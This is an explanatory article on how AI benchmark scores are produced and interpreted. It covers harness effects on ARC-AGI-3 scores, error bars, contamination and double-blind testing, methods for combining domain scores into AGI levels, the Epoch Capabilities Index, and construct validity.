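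The adapter seems closer to the conditions of the human study. People remember what they were thinking as they play, so a harness that discards a model's reasoning imposes a handicap that no human player had. The adapter also contains no knowledge of the games, unlike the harness made for Claude Opus 4.6. However, ARC Prize can reasonably reply that a system that needs a particular company's software to remember its plans is not yet as adaptable as a person. The standard harness is not perfectly neutral either, because it favours models that are good at writing notes.

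Burnell and colleagues prefer to test a system together with its built-in tools, partly because companies often do not disclose how the parts work and outsiders may be unable to separate them. They acknowledge the drawback that the intelligence a tester attributes to a model then depends on the harness, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

The calculator comparison fits PRO-LONG, another ARC Prize experiment, better than it fits the adapter. In this setup, Astra could write and run its own code. For a maze game with guards and moving patrols, it wrote one program to find a route, another to handle combat and a third to model the patrols. The human players could not run code and had no scratch pad, so ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

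Someone comparing OpenAI's models with another company's should start with the standard scores. A business that already uses OpenAI's software will learn more from the adapter scores, since they show the performance it would get. Neither should compare scores across harnesses, but many people did. Constantin found that the most widely shared comparison set Astra's 99.9 per cent, from the adapter, against Sol's 7.8, from the standard harness, and that her own publication, The Next Web, had repeated it. On the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7 to Sol's 7.8. That is still a very large improvement, but Astra missed more than a third of the possible score.

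Constantin also reports that, after the launch, OpenAI revised five of the metrics it had published for Astra. This attribution follows the article's introduction, but a short summary attached to the article can be read to mean that ARC Prize made the revisions.

The harness still mattered for the next generation of models. GPT-6.2 Astra had OpenAI's memory features when it got its perfect score, and the best commercial score under standard conditions was almost 19 points lower.

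### Error bars

Even under fixed conditions, a score depends partly on chance. Language models usually choose their words with some randomness, so the same model may answer a question correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. The choice of questions matters too, because the model might have scored higher on another set of equally hard questions. MLCommons, a consortium that runs a safety benchmark called AILuminate, warns that results vary considerably with the selection of prompts, and that using software to grade answers to subjective questions adds further noise.

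An error bar shows roughly how large the effect of luck could be. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. If the questions are a random sample of all the questions the testers might have asked, the standard error is

√(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 100) = 0.04

or 4 percentage points. A 95 per cent interval extends about two standard errors each way, so it runs from roughly 72 to 88. With 1,600 questions, the same score would have an interval of 78 to 82. Making the interval a quarter as wide requires 16 times as many questions.

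Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Preview)* (2025), a test of expert knowledge, shows how error bars can affect a ranking. Its scores are long out of date, but the method is still useful. One model ranked second with 9.15 per cent, plus or minus 1.09, so its interval began at 8.06. A model that scored 7.22 per cent shared second place because its interval reached 8.20 and so overlapped with that one. A model that scored 7.07 per cent ranked third because its interval ended at 8.04, just short of an overlap.

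One model can be better than another even when their intervals overlap. Suppose one model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and another gets the same 80 right plus 8 more. Their intervals overlap, but the second model was right on all eight questions where their results differed. If the models were equally good, the chance of this would be 1 in 256, the same as getting eight heads in a row from a fair coin. Readers can make this more sensitive comparison when testers publish the results for each question.

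Repeating the same 100 questions reduces the effect of chance in the model's answers but not in the choice of questions. Five runs on 100 questions are therefore less informative than one run on 500 different questions, though they are often easier to arrange. Google's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Evaluation* (2026) reports the company's scores on SWE-Bench Pro, a programming benchmark, as averages of five runs.

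### Humanity's First Exam

Averages can hide unreliability that matters to users. A model that adds up an invoice correctly four times out of five averages 80 per cent, but is too unreliable to do the accounts unsupervised. Humanity's First Exam, Google DeepMind's set of everyday questions, measures this unreliability directly. Kelly and his co-authors based its new questions on widely shared examples of models failing at easy tasks. One asks how many coffee mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

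Humanity's First Exam has 544 prompts in 136 families of four. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, explains that each family consists of an original question and three variations with different wording, objects or layout. The testers give each prompt to a model four times. On the strictest measure, a model gets credit for a family only if all 16 answers are correct.

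The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent of prompts correctly on a single try. When they only had to succeed once in several tries, they solved every family. On the strictest measure, their scores ranged from 80.5 to 92.4 per cent and averaged 85.8. GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest score. Smaller models did much worse, and one scored only 18.6 per cent.

The best models' strict scores are higher than they would be if mistakes were independent. In that case, a model with a 97 per cent chance of getting each answer right would get 16 in a row only 61 per cent of the time. The actual average of 85.8 suggests that mistakes cluster, so a model that fails a prompt once is likely to fail it or a similar one again. Clustered mistakes are easier to work around, because users can learn which tasks to avoid. Problems with visual perception caused 73 per cent of the wrong answers. Rojas reports that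 the most common errors were misjudging a position, direction or path in a picture, followed by miscounting objects. Giving models more time to reason helped much less with pictures than with text.

The testers calculated uncertainty intervals by family, because four versions of the same question are not four independent pieces of evidence. They used a method called the bootstrap, in which they drew 136 families at random from the original 136, allowing repeats, and recalculated the score. They did this 10,000 times to see how much the score varied. A rough calculation for GPT-6.2 Astra's 92.4 per cent gives an interval of up to 4.5 points either way. Treating all 544 prompts as independent would halve the width of the interval and overstate the score's certainty.

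The exam is a collection of known weak spots. Its designers kept an original question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts, and only if a failure would look absurd for such a capable system. The results are useful for comparing models and for checking whether the weaknesses disappear, but they don't show how often models fail at easy questions in general, so it would be a mistake to conclude that the best model fails 8 per cent of everyday tasks. A comparison with people would also need to hold them to the same rule, since someone who answers 16 easy questions about pictures may well get one wrong.

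Each prompt in the exam takes a single exchange, without outside tools. Kelly and his co-authors chose this format so that the results would reflect the model and not its harness. This format avoids most of the dispute over Astra, but the exam cannot measure how reliably a model carries out a long task.

### Keeping the questions out of training

Repeat runs cannot correct a score that is too high every time. This happens with contamination, the presence of test questions or their answers in a model's training data. Suppose a model would get 60 per cent on a test of 100 questions it had never seen, but 20 of them were in its training data and it has memorised the answers. It gets those 20 right, plus 60 per cent of the other 80, for a total of 68. Repeating the test would give a score of about 68 each time.

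The usual precaution is to keep some questions private. AILuminate has 12,000 public practice prompts in each language and another 12,000 private ones for the official test, according to MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*. Humanity's First Exam has 112 public prompts and 432 private ones. Testers can also use the split to look for contamination. If a model does much better on the public questions than on equally hard private ones, it has probably seen the public ones.

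Private questions are hard to keep private when a company won't share its model, because the tester normally has to send them to the company's computers to run the test. ARC Prize calls the games it used for Astra "semi-private". Companies can promise not to keep a record of the questions, and Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, say that such promises, along with contracts, have long kept outside tests confidential at Google. However, readers have no way to check whether a company has kept its promise.

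In August 2026, Google DeepMind and several partners tried a double-blind method of testing a model, which keeps each side's secrets without depending on a promise. The evaluator cannot see the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and Google cannot see the evaluator's prompts. The term comes from medical trials in which neither patients nor doctors know who is getting the real treatment.

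Both secrets go into an enclave, a sealed part of a computer that even the computer's owner should not be able to inspect. Software called PySyft, from the non-profit OpenMined, lets each side submit its code and confidential material, manages their approval, and runs the test inside the enclave. Cryptographic checks give both sides evidence that their material stayed private. These checks are especially important because the enclaves were on Google's own cloud service, so the company under test also owned the computers.

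OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes two tests. AVERI, an evaluation organisation, used unreleased prompts from MLCommons, and the Singapore AI Safety Institute used its own. Google couldn't see the prompts or the model's responses, since a response often reveals the prompt. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute had rehearsed a similar procedure in 2024 with an old public model and a public dataset, so neither side had anything confidential to protect.

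The announcements from Google DeepMind and OpenMined give no scores, so the pilot is evidence only about the method. The model tested was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, as *Google DeepMind Seals Gemini Test to Protect Benchmarks* (Abdullahi, 2026) also reported. OpenMined's description of it as "frontier-class" is generous, because it is a small model and Google had already published results for a newer version, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, in March. A company might be less willing to put its best model through the same procedure.

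An enclave can stop questions from leaking during a test, but it can't show that they hadn't leaked earlier. It also doesn't stop a company from training a model on thousands of questions of the same type, which seems to have happened with the ARC puzzles. And privacy alone doesn't show that the model in the enclave is the one the company sells. An evaluator could look for differences by comparing both versions' answers to some public questions.

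### What another team needs to know

Once a company withdraws a model, outsiders can no longer repeat its tests, and they can check its old scores only if somebody saved the answers. Google, for example, was due to retire Gemini 2.5 Flash on 16 October, and a team using it described its search for a replacement in *Benchmark*, a post on a Google developer forum. The team's comparison was informal, as many are. It collected one answer from each of three models to each of 12 prompts, which was probably enough to choose a tool for its own product but too little to show which model was better in general.

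Company reports often contain some of the necessary details. Google's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Model Evaluation* (2026) gives the model version's exact name and states that the tests used default sampling settings and a high thinking level, with scores taken from single attempts unless otherwise noted. The report on Gemini 3.5 Flash names the harness for two of its programming tests. One is the benchmark's default, but the other is an internal version of Google's own software, so another team could not reproduce that result exactly.

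At a minimum, a report should state:

- the exact version of the model, the date of the test, and settings such as reasoning effort
- the full instructions, and either the code of the harness or a description detailed enough to rebuild it, including what the model could remember and which tools it could use
- any limits on time, money or number of attempts
- how many questions the test had, where they came from, which are public, and who could see the private ones before and during the test
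- the scoring rule, including who or what graded the answers and what counts as an attempt. ARC Prize, for example, does not count tool calls, reasoning steps or retries as actions
- how many runs the testers made under each setting, with the results of all of them and not only the best
- the error bars, and whether they cover luck in the choice of questions, luck in the model's answers, or both
- how many people took the test, how the testers recruited and paid them, what help they had, and how the human score treats people who failed or gave up

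## Turning results into one score or one level

Testing a system on ten abilities produces ten results, but a claim about AGI usually comes with one number or one level. Choosing a rule for combining the results means taking a position on what generality is, because the rule determines whether strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. A pupil's good history mark can offset a bad geography mark in a school average, but a learner driver who goes through a red light fails the test even after parking perfectly.

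### What one zero does to GPT-5

Hendrycks and colleagues weight their ten domains equally, so the total is the average of the ten percentages. Both models in the table are now old, but they show how much the overall result depends on the rule for combining scores.

| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 80% | 90% |
| Reading and writing | 60% | 100% |
| Mathematics | 40% | 100% |
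| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 70% |
| Working memory | 20% | 40% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 40% | 40% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 40% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 60% |
| Speed | 30% | 30% |
| Arithmetic mean | 27% | 57% |
| Geometric mean | 0% | 0% |
| Minimum | 0% | 0% |

The geometric mean is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, so a single zero makes it zero. The minimum is the lowest score. GPT-5 scores zero under both rules because it could not store new long-term memories, so it looks no better than GPT-4 even though it improved in seven domains.

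Now suppose GPT-5 had some ability to store memories and was otherwise the same.

| Memory storage | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 57% | 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 57% | 39% | 1% |
| 10% | 58% | 49% | 10% |
| 30% | 60% | 54% | 30% |

The arithmetic mean barely changes. The geometric mean rises by 39 points when the memory score goes from 0% to 1%, but by only about 16 more when it goes from 1% to 30%, so one small mark from a tester can greatly change the result. The minimum is less erratic, but it reflects only one of the ten results.

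Under all three rules, a system reaches 100 per cent only if it scores 100 in every domain. Below that, the rules can give the same system different overall scores. The choice of rule therefore affects whether a model counts as halfway to AGI, but not whether it counts as AGI, at least for people who accept these domains and pass marks.

### A score that averages over the rules

In *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, Fourati (2025) objects that an arithmetic mean can make a system seem general even when it fails completely at something essential. People's abilities depend on one another; poor working memory, for example, limits reasoning. Fourati concludes that general intelligence requires adequate ability in every domain, and proposes a measure that penalises imbalance.

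It uses a family of averages called power means:

power mean = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) ÷ 10)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to s₁₀ are the domain scores, and *p* controls how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. If there were only two domains and a system scored 90 and 10, its overall score at *p* = 1 would be the arithmetic mean, 50. As *p* approaches 0, the score approaches the geometric mean, 30. At *p* = −1 it is the harmonic mean, 18, and as *p* keeps falling it approaches the minimum, 10.

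Fourati calculates the power mean for every *p* from −1 to 1 and plots the results as a curve. The final score is the curve's average height, which is the area under it divided by its width. A balanced system has a nearly flat curve, while an uneven system's curve drops steeply as *p* falls.

| | *p* = 1 | *p* = 0.5 | *p* = 0 | *p* = −0.5 | *p* = −1 | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
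| GPT-4 | 27% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 58% | 50% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 24% |

The 58 comes from an earlier version of GPT-5's domain scores. GPT-5's geometric mean is really zero. The calculation gives 16 because it replaces each zero with a tiny positive number, and a number a thousand times smaller would have given 8. The area under the curve is much less sensitive to this replacement, and with a true zero it would be about 22 instead of 24.

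The score depends far more on the range of *p*. If Fourati had averaged from 0 to 1, GPT-5 would have scored about 46. With the range from −1 to 1, a system that was perfect in nine domains and had no ability in the tenth would score less than 40, although its arithmetic mean would be 90. Whether that is too harsh depends on which ability is missing and what the system has to do. A translator who forgot each day's work overnight could still translate a page each morning, but could not run a year-long project. Averaging over many rules avoids choosing one, but it doesn't show which abilities can compensate for a lack of others.

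Fourati points out that two versions of GPT-5 scored about 10 and 18 per cent on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which is closer to 24 than to 58. This is weak support for the lower figure, because a percentage on a puzzle test depends on how hard the puzzles are, and GPT-5 might have scored close to 58 per cent on an easier set.

The same choice of rule for combining scores comes up within each domain. GPT-5's 70 for on-the-spot reasoning is a weighted average of five skills, including a zero for adaptation. Fourati calculates that a weighted geometric mean would reduce the 70 to 19. Objecting to a high mathematics score offsetting a low memory score, while letting deduction offset adaptation, requires a reason to treat skills within a domain differently from the domains themselves.

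The newest model that Fourati scored is Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, which got 67 per cent. That score summarises 17 benchmarks instead of the ten domains, so it doesn't mean that Gemini 3 Pro is nearly three times as general as GPT-5. One of the benchmarks, MathArena Apex, consists of very hard contest problems, and GPT-5.1 scored 1 per cent on it. The measure counts this as a severe weakness, although most people would presumably do no better. A power mean doesn't distinguish between low scores caused by a weak system and those caused by a hard test.

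### Gates for levels

Requiring a pass in every area can also make a list of levels testable. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (Chojecki, 2025) proposes a scheme in which testers sort their tests into families, such as reasoning, planning and tool use, and set a threshold for each family at each level. A system reaches a level only if its worst result in every family meets the threshold. It must also keep passing when testers make controlled changes to the tests.

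Gates require a system to pass every task family at a level, which avoids the dispute over what "most" tasks means in DeepMind's 2023 grid. To show that a system has not reached level 3, a critic needs to find only one family where it reliably falls short.

*The Geometry of Benchmarks* leaves the thresholds as symbols. About two weeks earlier, Chojecki (2025), in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, had proposed numbers for a closely related scale. The paper scores ten abilities from 0 to 1, and these are six of them:

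| Ability | Level 2: self-improving AI | Level 3: "baby AGI" | Level 4: full AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Generality | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Planning | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Memory | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Self-revision | Above 0 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Coordination | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.70 |

All three levels also require the system to keep improving itself, so a system that matched professionals at everything but had stopped improving would not count as full AGI.

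The thresholds look exact, but 0.90 has no meaning until someone fixes the ends of the scale. The evaluator chooses a lower anchor, such as the result of a well-tuned existing model, and an upper anchor, such as the result of an expert team. The score is then

(raw result − lower anchor) ÷ (upper anchor − lower anchor)

Suppose a system's raw result for planning is 76, and the anchors are 40 and 80. Its score is 0.90, so it passes the planning gate for full AGI. If the evaluator had recruited a stronger team that reached 90, the same result would score 0.72, which is only enough for level 3.

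Chojecki calls the thresholds defaults that particular fields may tighten, and asks evaluators to publish their anchors and keep them fixed while a leaderboard is running. This prevents unannounced changes but doesn't justify the thresholds themselves. A company has an interest in low thresholds for its own models, so an independent body should set them. It could base them on measured human performance, or on the harm a failure would cause, which would make the threshold higher for prescribing medicine than for writing advertisements. It should publish the thresholds before anyone sees the results.

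Chojecki's level 4 is also unclear about how general a system must be. The description requires parity with human professionals in all families of tasks, but the table requires a generality score of 0.90, which a system could reach by covering nine families in ten if the anchors were 0 and 100 per cent.

Luck is a bigger problem for gates than for averages. If a system has a 95 per cent chance of passing each of ten gates, and the results are independent, it has a 60 per cent chance of passing them all. If each family has three sets of tests and the system must pass all 30, the chance falls to 21 per cent. Adding tests makes a level harder to reach even when the new tests are no harder than the old ones, so evaluators need to decide in advance how many tests to use and how many repeats to allow.

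Chojecki also calculates a total for each system as a weighted geometric mean. Systems at levels 0 and 1 score zero on self-revision by definition, so their totals are all zero, even though the gates can distinguish a simple script from a capable assistant.

### Putting different benchmarks on one scale

Averages and gates work best when every system takes the same tests, but developers rarely run old models on new benchmarks, or new models on benchmarks that have become too easy. Exam designers have a similar problem when people answer different questions, and they can solve it with item response theory, a statistical method that estimates each person's ability and each question's difficulty together. Someone who gets hard questions right then scores higher than someone who gets the same number of easy ones right.

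The research group Epoch AI uses a similar method for its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from 41 benchmarks. The formula comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* is how steeply scores rise with capability. This is the same S-shaped curve that METR uses for time horizons. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. Unlike ordinary item response theory, the method uses a model's overall score on each benchmark, because results for individual questions are often unavailable.

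Two real models show how the method links benchmarks. GPT-5 mini scored 78 per cent on OTIS Mock AIME, a mathematics contest, and 19 per cent on the much harder FrontierMath. GPT-5 nano scored 8 per cent on FrontierMath. Suppose nobody had given nano the easier test, and that *a* is 1 for both benchmarks. Rearranging the formula gives

C − D = ln(score ÷ (1 − score))

| | OTIS Mock AIME | FrontierMath |
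|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 78%, so C − D = 1.27 | 19%, so C − D = −1.45 |
| GPT-5 nano | Not tested | 8%, so C − D = −2.44 |

Mini's two results show that FrontierMath is 1.27 + 1.45 = 2.72 units harder than the contest. The FrontierMath column shows that nano is 0.99 units less capable than mini. Nano's C − D on the contest should therefore be about 0.27 (1.27 − 0.99, allowing for rounding), which corresponds to a score of 57 per cent. If a third model had taken only the contest, the researchers could still put it on the same scale and compare it with nano, although the two had no test in common.

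A computer adjusts the capabilities, difficulties and slopes until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. Ho and colleagues did this with 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They included only models with results on at least four benchmarks, so there would be enough overlap.

The formula uses only the difference between *C* and *D*, so adding 10 to both would not change the result. Doubling both and halving *a* would not change it either. The researchers therefore have to choose a zero and a unit, and Epoch AI does this by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It warns that an index value is meaningful only in comparison with others. The scale has no maximum, and no score on it is defined as AGI.

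### Latest values and rates of change

These values come from data that Epoch AI collected on 1 September 2026. Each model had the highest score when it came out.

| Model | Released | Index | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8 to 130.1 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9 to 143.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | Fixed |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.1 | 151.3 to 155.1 |
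| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0 to 164.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |

The last two are too close for the table to show which is better. Epoch has since adopted a Bayesian model, which expresses uncertainty as probabilities. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) reports that the change gives better-justified intervals and allows direct comparisons between AI models.

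In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gave GPT-6 Astra a score of 166 after its release, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that by 23 October, Fable 5.1 had risen to 166, tied with Gemini 4 Argon, and Astra shared first place with Claude Opus 5.5. A model's score can change even when the model doesn't, because Epoch recalculates the whole scale when new results arrive. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra led in November, but when Hong (2026) tested them in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, neither met the standard Epoch sets for its own employees.

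A continuous scale can show how fast the best models are improving, which a list of levels can't do. Epoch AI fitted one straight line to the record-setting models from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, and another to the reasoning models that set records from September 2024 to June 2026. The first line rises by 6 points a year and the second by 14. The scale can also show how long a lead lasts. GPT-4 held the top score for about a year, and Epoch found that the next longest lead, o1's, lasted a little over three months.

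The second line reaches about 170 if extended to 1 January 2027, and Epoch's 90 per cent interval for a record-setting model on that date is 166 to 176. Epoch fitted the line using record-setting models from no later than June. The line gives 165 to 166 for September, when Astra came out and scored 166. One success doesn't prove that the trend will continue. Ho and colleagues found that a line drawn in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated progress over the following year, because reasoning models were just arriving.

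Changes of pace are harder to establish than the overall rise. Epoch AI estimates that progress sped up by 90 per cent in April 2024. However, when Ho and colleagues tested a method for detecting such changes on simulated data with no acceleration, it gave a false positive 38 per cent of the time on average. METR's time horizons also began to grow faster in 2024, which makes a false positive less likely in this case.

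Rates like these are meaningful only if a point represents the same amount all the way up the scale. If the formula is right, points are equal in the sense that each one multiplies a model's odds of success on a given benchmark by the same factor, but they may not add equally to a model's usefulness. When Epoch launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon, so a steady rise in the index could mean rapid growth in the length of tasks that models can complete.

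### One main ability and comparable conditions

The formula gives each model a single capability value, so it assumes that a model's scores on different benchmarks mostly rise and fall together. Epoch AI found partial support for this when it compared how 17 benchmarks ranked models. It used a correlation that equals 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.79 for pairs of benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories.

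The remaining differences can matter to a buyer. Lee also reports separate indices for mathematics and software engineering. Astra scored a record 170 in mathematics but only 164 in software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scored 167. A software company that looked only at the overall index would have picked Astra, the weaker model for software engineering. Ho and colleagues found a similar pattern in older models. Several Claude models did better on programming than the formula predicted, and worse on a test that involves images.

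The index treats weaknesses more like the school's average than like the driving test. A very low result on one benchmark lowers a model's score somewhat, but good results elsewhere can outweigh it. An ability that none of the benchmarks tests has no effect, and Ho and colleagues say their selection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. Here too, the score depends on how researchers divide up the tests, because splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence.

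The index also assumes that the scores come from comparable conditions. Epoch runs some benchmarks itself in a consistent way, but takes other results from outside sources, which may use different harnesses. Ho and colleagues left out systems with software built for one particular benchmark, and used a model's highest result when it had several under different settings. Companies may also publish only their best results. Epoch tries to reduce this bias by adding its own tests and results from independent leaderboards.

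Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores at maximum reasoning effort, 62.7 and 98.6 per cent, show how much a harness could matter. If *a* were 1 for that benchmark, the formula would place two models with these scores 3.7 units apart, nearly four times the gap between GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano in the earlier example. The index averages over many benchmarks, so one such result would move it much less.

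## Checking that a score measures what it is said to measure

A test can be fair and have narrow error bars but still provide little evidence of the ability it is named after. Suppose a model gets 95 per cent on GSM8K, a set of primary-school maths word problems. That score is good evidence that the model can solve such problems, weaker evidence that it can reason logically, and very weak evidence that it could audit a company's accounts. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (2023) follows the psychologist Samuel Messick, who held that researchers should validate the inferences people draw from a score, not the test itself.

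### Four checks

Content validity is the degree to which a test's questions represent every important part of the construct. To check it, a tester can list the parts and count the questions on each. Bean and colleagues point to a gap in AIME, an American mathematics contest that researchers often reuse to test AI. The contest does not allow calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A model could do well on AIME and still make mistakes with larger numbers, which are difficult for language models.

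Another check is to compare scores on the test with scores on other tests. They should correlate strongly with scores on tests of the same construct (convergent validity) and less with scores on tests of different constructs (discriminant validity). BBQ did badly on both, since Desai and colleagues found this bias benchmark closer to reasoning benchmarks than to other bias benchmarks. Discriminant validity matters a great deal in AI because most benchmarks correlate with one another to some extent. In Epoch AI's comparison, even benchmarks from different categories had a median correlation of 0.68. If a new mathematics test had a correlation of 0.7 with existing mathematics tests, that would be only slightly higher than the correlation expected from a typical test of something else.

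Predictive validity is how well a score predicts performance elsewhere. METR's time horizons, for example, come mostly from programming tasks. According to Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter when a model has to operate a computer by looking at the screen. At 100 times shorter, a five-hour horizon would become three minutes. But the two kinds of horizon have grown at about the same rate, so METR's horizons may predict how fast models improve at screen-based work, even though they greatly overstate how well models do it.

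Finally, a score should stay roughly the same when the tester changes something irrelevant, such as the names in a word problem. Bean and colleagues report that models did significantly worse on new questions resembling GSM8K's, probably because the original questions had leaked into their training data. A score can also depend on the format of the answer. About a fifth of the benchmarks they reviewed require a structured format such as JSON, so a model could lose the mark for a correct answer because of a missing bracket. A tester can measure formatting separately or let the model try again.

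It can be hard to change only the irrelevant part of a test. Mantell and Stewart describe tests on Slay the Spire, a strategy video game that came out nearly a decade ago and that models know a lot about. GPT-6 Astra won 17 per cent of its games at the hardest setting. To see how much prior knowledge had helped, Epoch AI's researchers also tested Astra on the sequel, which came out in 2026, and it won 35 per cent at the hardest setting. But the sequel's hardest setting is easier. The best human players win an estimated 95 per cent of games on it, compared with 85 per cent in the original. The result suggests that Astra can play a less familiar game reasonably well, but it doesn't show how much prior knowledge helped Astra in the original.

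### What the designers of 445 benchmarks reported

Bean and colleagues studied how often benchmark designers publish evidence of this kind. They began with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, starting in 2018 or 2020, depending on the conference, and ending in 2024. They searched titles and abstracts for "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model", which left 2,189 articles. They used GPT-4o mini, a small language model, to narrow these to 522, and 29 experts read those and kept 445. Each of the 445 introduced a new benchmark, or substantially changed an old one, and reported how language models performed on it.

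An expert then answered a fixed list of questions about each article's definition of the construct, tasks, scoring and claims. To check how much the answers depended on the reader, the team reviewed 46 articles twice. Agreement averaged 0.52, where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance. This is only moderate, so small differences between the percentages below mean little.

| What the article did | Share of the 445 |
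|---|---|
| Gave some evidence or argument that the benchmark is valid | 53.4% |
| Compared it with benchmarks of similar constructs | 35.2% |
| Compared models with people | 32.4% |
| Compared the test with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Chose at least some tasks at random from a defined set | 17.1% |
| Used error bars or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

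The first figure is generous because it includes articles that only suggested their design captured users' intentions better. Many designers also chose tasks from whatever data was easy to get. This was their only method in 12.3 per cent of cases and one of several in another 27.0 per cent. The total is 39.3 per cent, although the paper's recommendations mention only the 27.0 per cent.

The review covers what designers wrote, so a benchmark whose designers gave no argument for its validity could still be valid. It also leaves out tests that need sound or video and tests that companies released without peer review, including some of the most widely quoted.

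Bean and colleagues recommend that benchmark designers define what they want to measure, measure only that, choose representative tasks, acknowledge the limits of any data they reuse, prepare for contamination, compare models with proper statistics, analyse the errors, and explain why the benchmark is valid.

Analysing the errors probably takes the least work of these for an existing benchmark, since the answers already exist. GSM8K's designers wrote that its difficulty came from both reading comprehension and logical reasoning, but they did not analyse the models' mistakes. If most mistakes came from misreading the question, a higher score might only reflect better reading. Arithmetic is a further complication, because the designers gave their own model a calculator and other testers might not. Bean and colleagues would let a model answer with an expression such as 3 × (12 − 4) and have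 the scoring software work it out. They consider GSM8K generally valid for primary-school mathematics, but have more doubts about its use as evidence of logical reasoning.

Outsiders can make these checks only if designers publish enough detail. Epoch AI reviews other groups' benchmarks, and in October 2026 it rated one as verified and three as flawed. It had too little information to rate four more.

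### Finding where a measure went wrong

When a benchmark fails one of these checks, its designer needs to know what to repair. Wallach, Desai and Pangakis (2024), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, distinguish four levels where the fault might lie. *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities* (2024) traces the scheme to the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier, who complained two decades earlier that their field paid too little attention to validity. The scheme might apply as follows to a planning test that uses farm-building games like those in Turn Bench.

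| Level | In a test of planning | A possible fault |
|---|---|---|
| Background concept | Everything people mean by "planning" | People mean incompatible things |
| Systematised concept | Choosing steps in advance and revising them when the situation changes | The definition omits planning with other people |
| Measurement instrument | Games in which the target changes partway | A player can win without revising the plan |
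| Individual measurements | The result of each game | The software records an unfinished farm as finished |

These faults need different repairs, and often different people to notice them. A manager who has never written a benchmark may see at once that the definition omits teamwork, while a programmer is more likely to find the recording error. Wallach and colleagues think a main advantage of the scheme is that people without technical training can join the debate about what a test should measure.

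*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen et al., 2025) also borrows from the theory of psychological testing and proposes a framework for AI evaluation centred on validity. Neither framework is evidence that a test works. A designer could fill in every row of the table for a bad test of planning and would still have to find out whether its scores predict how well models plan.

### Whether a finite test can represent general ability

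Coverage is hardest to establish for general intelligence, because nobody can list everything it includes. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), Raji, Bender and colleagues criticised AI researchers for treating a few influential benchmarks as milestones toward flexible, general systems. They saw this as a failure of construct validity. Any benchmark is a limited set of particular tasks, so a record score on it is not in itself progress toward general ability.

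A poll of 1,000 voters can represent a whole country because the pollster knows roughly who the voters are and can choose among them at random. Nobody has a list of all mental tasks from which to draw a similar sample. Random sampling is possible for narrower claims. For example, a benchmark that sampled at random from all the invoices a company received last year could represent that work very well. GDPval is somewhere in between, because its occupations came from a full list but its tasks did not.

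Another reply is that a finite test can refute a claim of generality even if it can't prove one. Shane Legg's proposed search for gaps is based on this idea. The searchers don't need a representative sample, because one clear, repeatable failure counts against the machine.

Hawkins (2025), in *Improving AGI Evaluation*, agrees that no perfect test of AGI exists, and argues that researchers have relied too much on artificial puzzles based on their intuitions about intelligence. He would rather test whether a system can do real work that goes beyond its training data. In one proposal, developers train a system only on material from before a certain date, then ask it for something that people produced later, such as the paper that introduced Bitcoin, which combined existing research and required no physical experiments. In another, they remove every text on a subject in one language from the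 training data, then ask the system to write a textbook on that subject in that language.

Success would be impressive in either case, but Hawkins reports no results. Outsiders can't retrain a company's model on restricted data, but they can still test it on problems that nobody had solved when its training ended. These tests would make it harder to explain a success as memorisation, but they would not settle the objection by Raji and colleagues, since writing a textbook is also a particular task.

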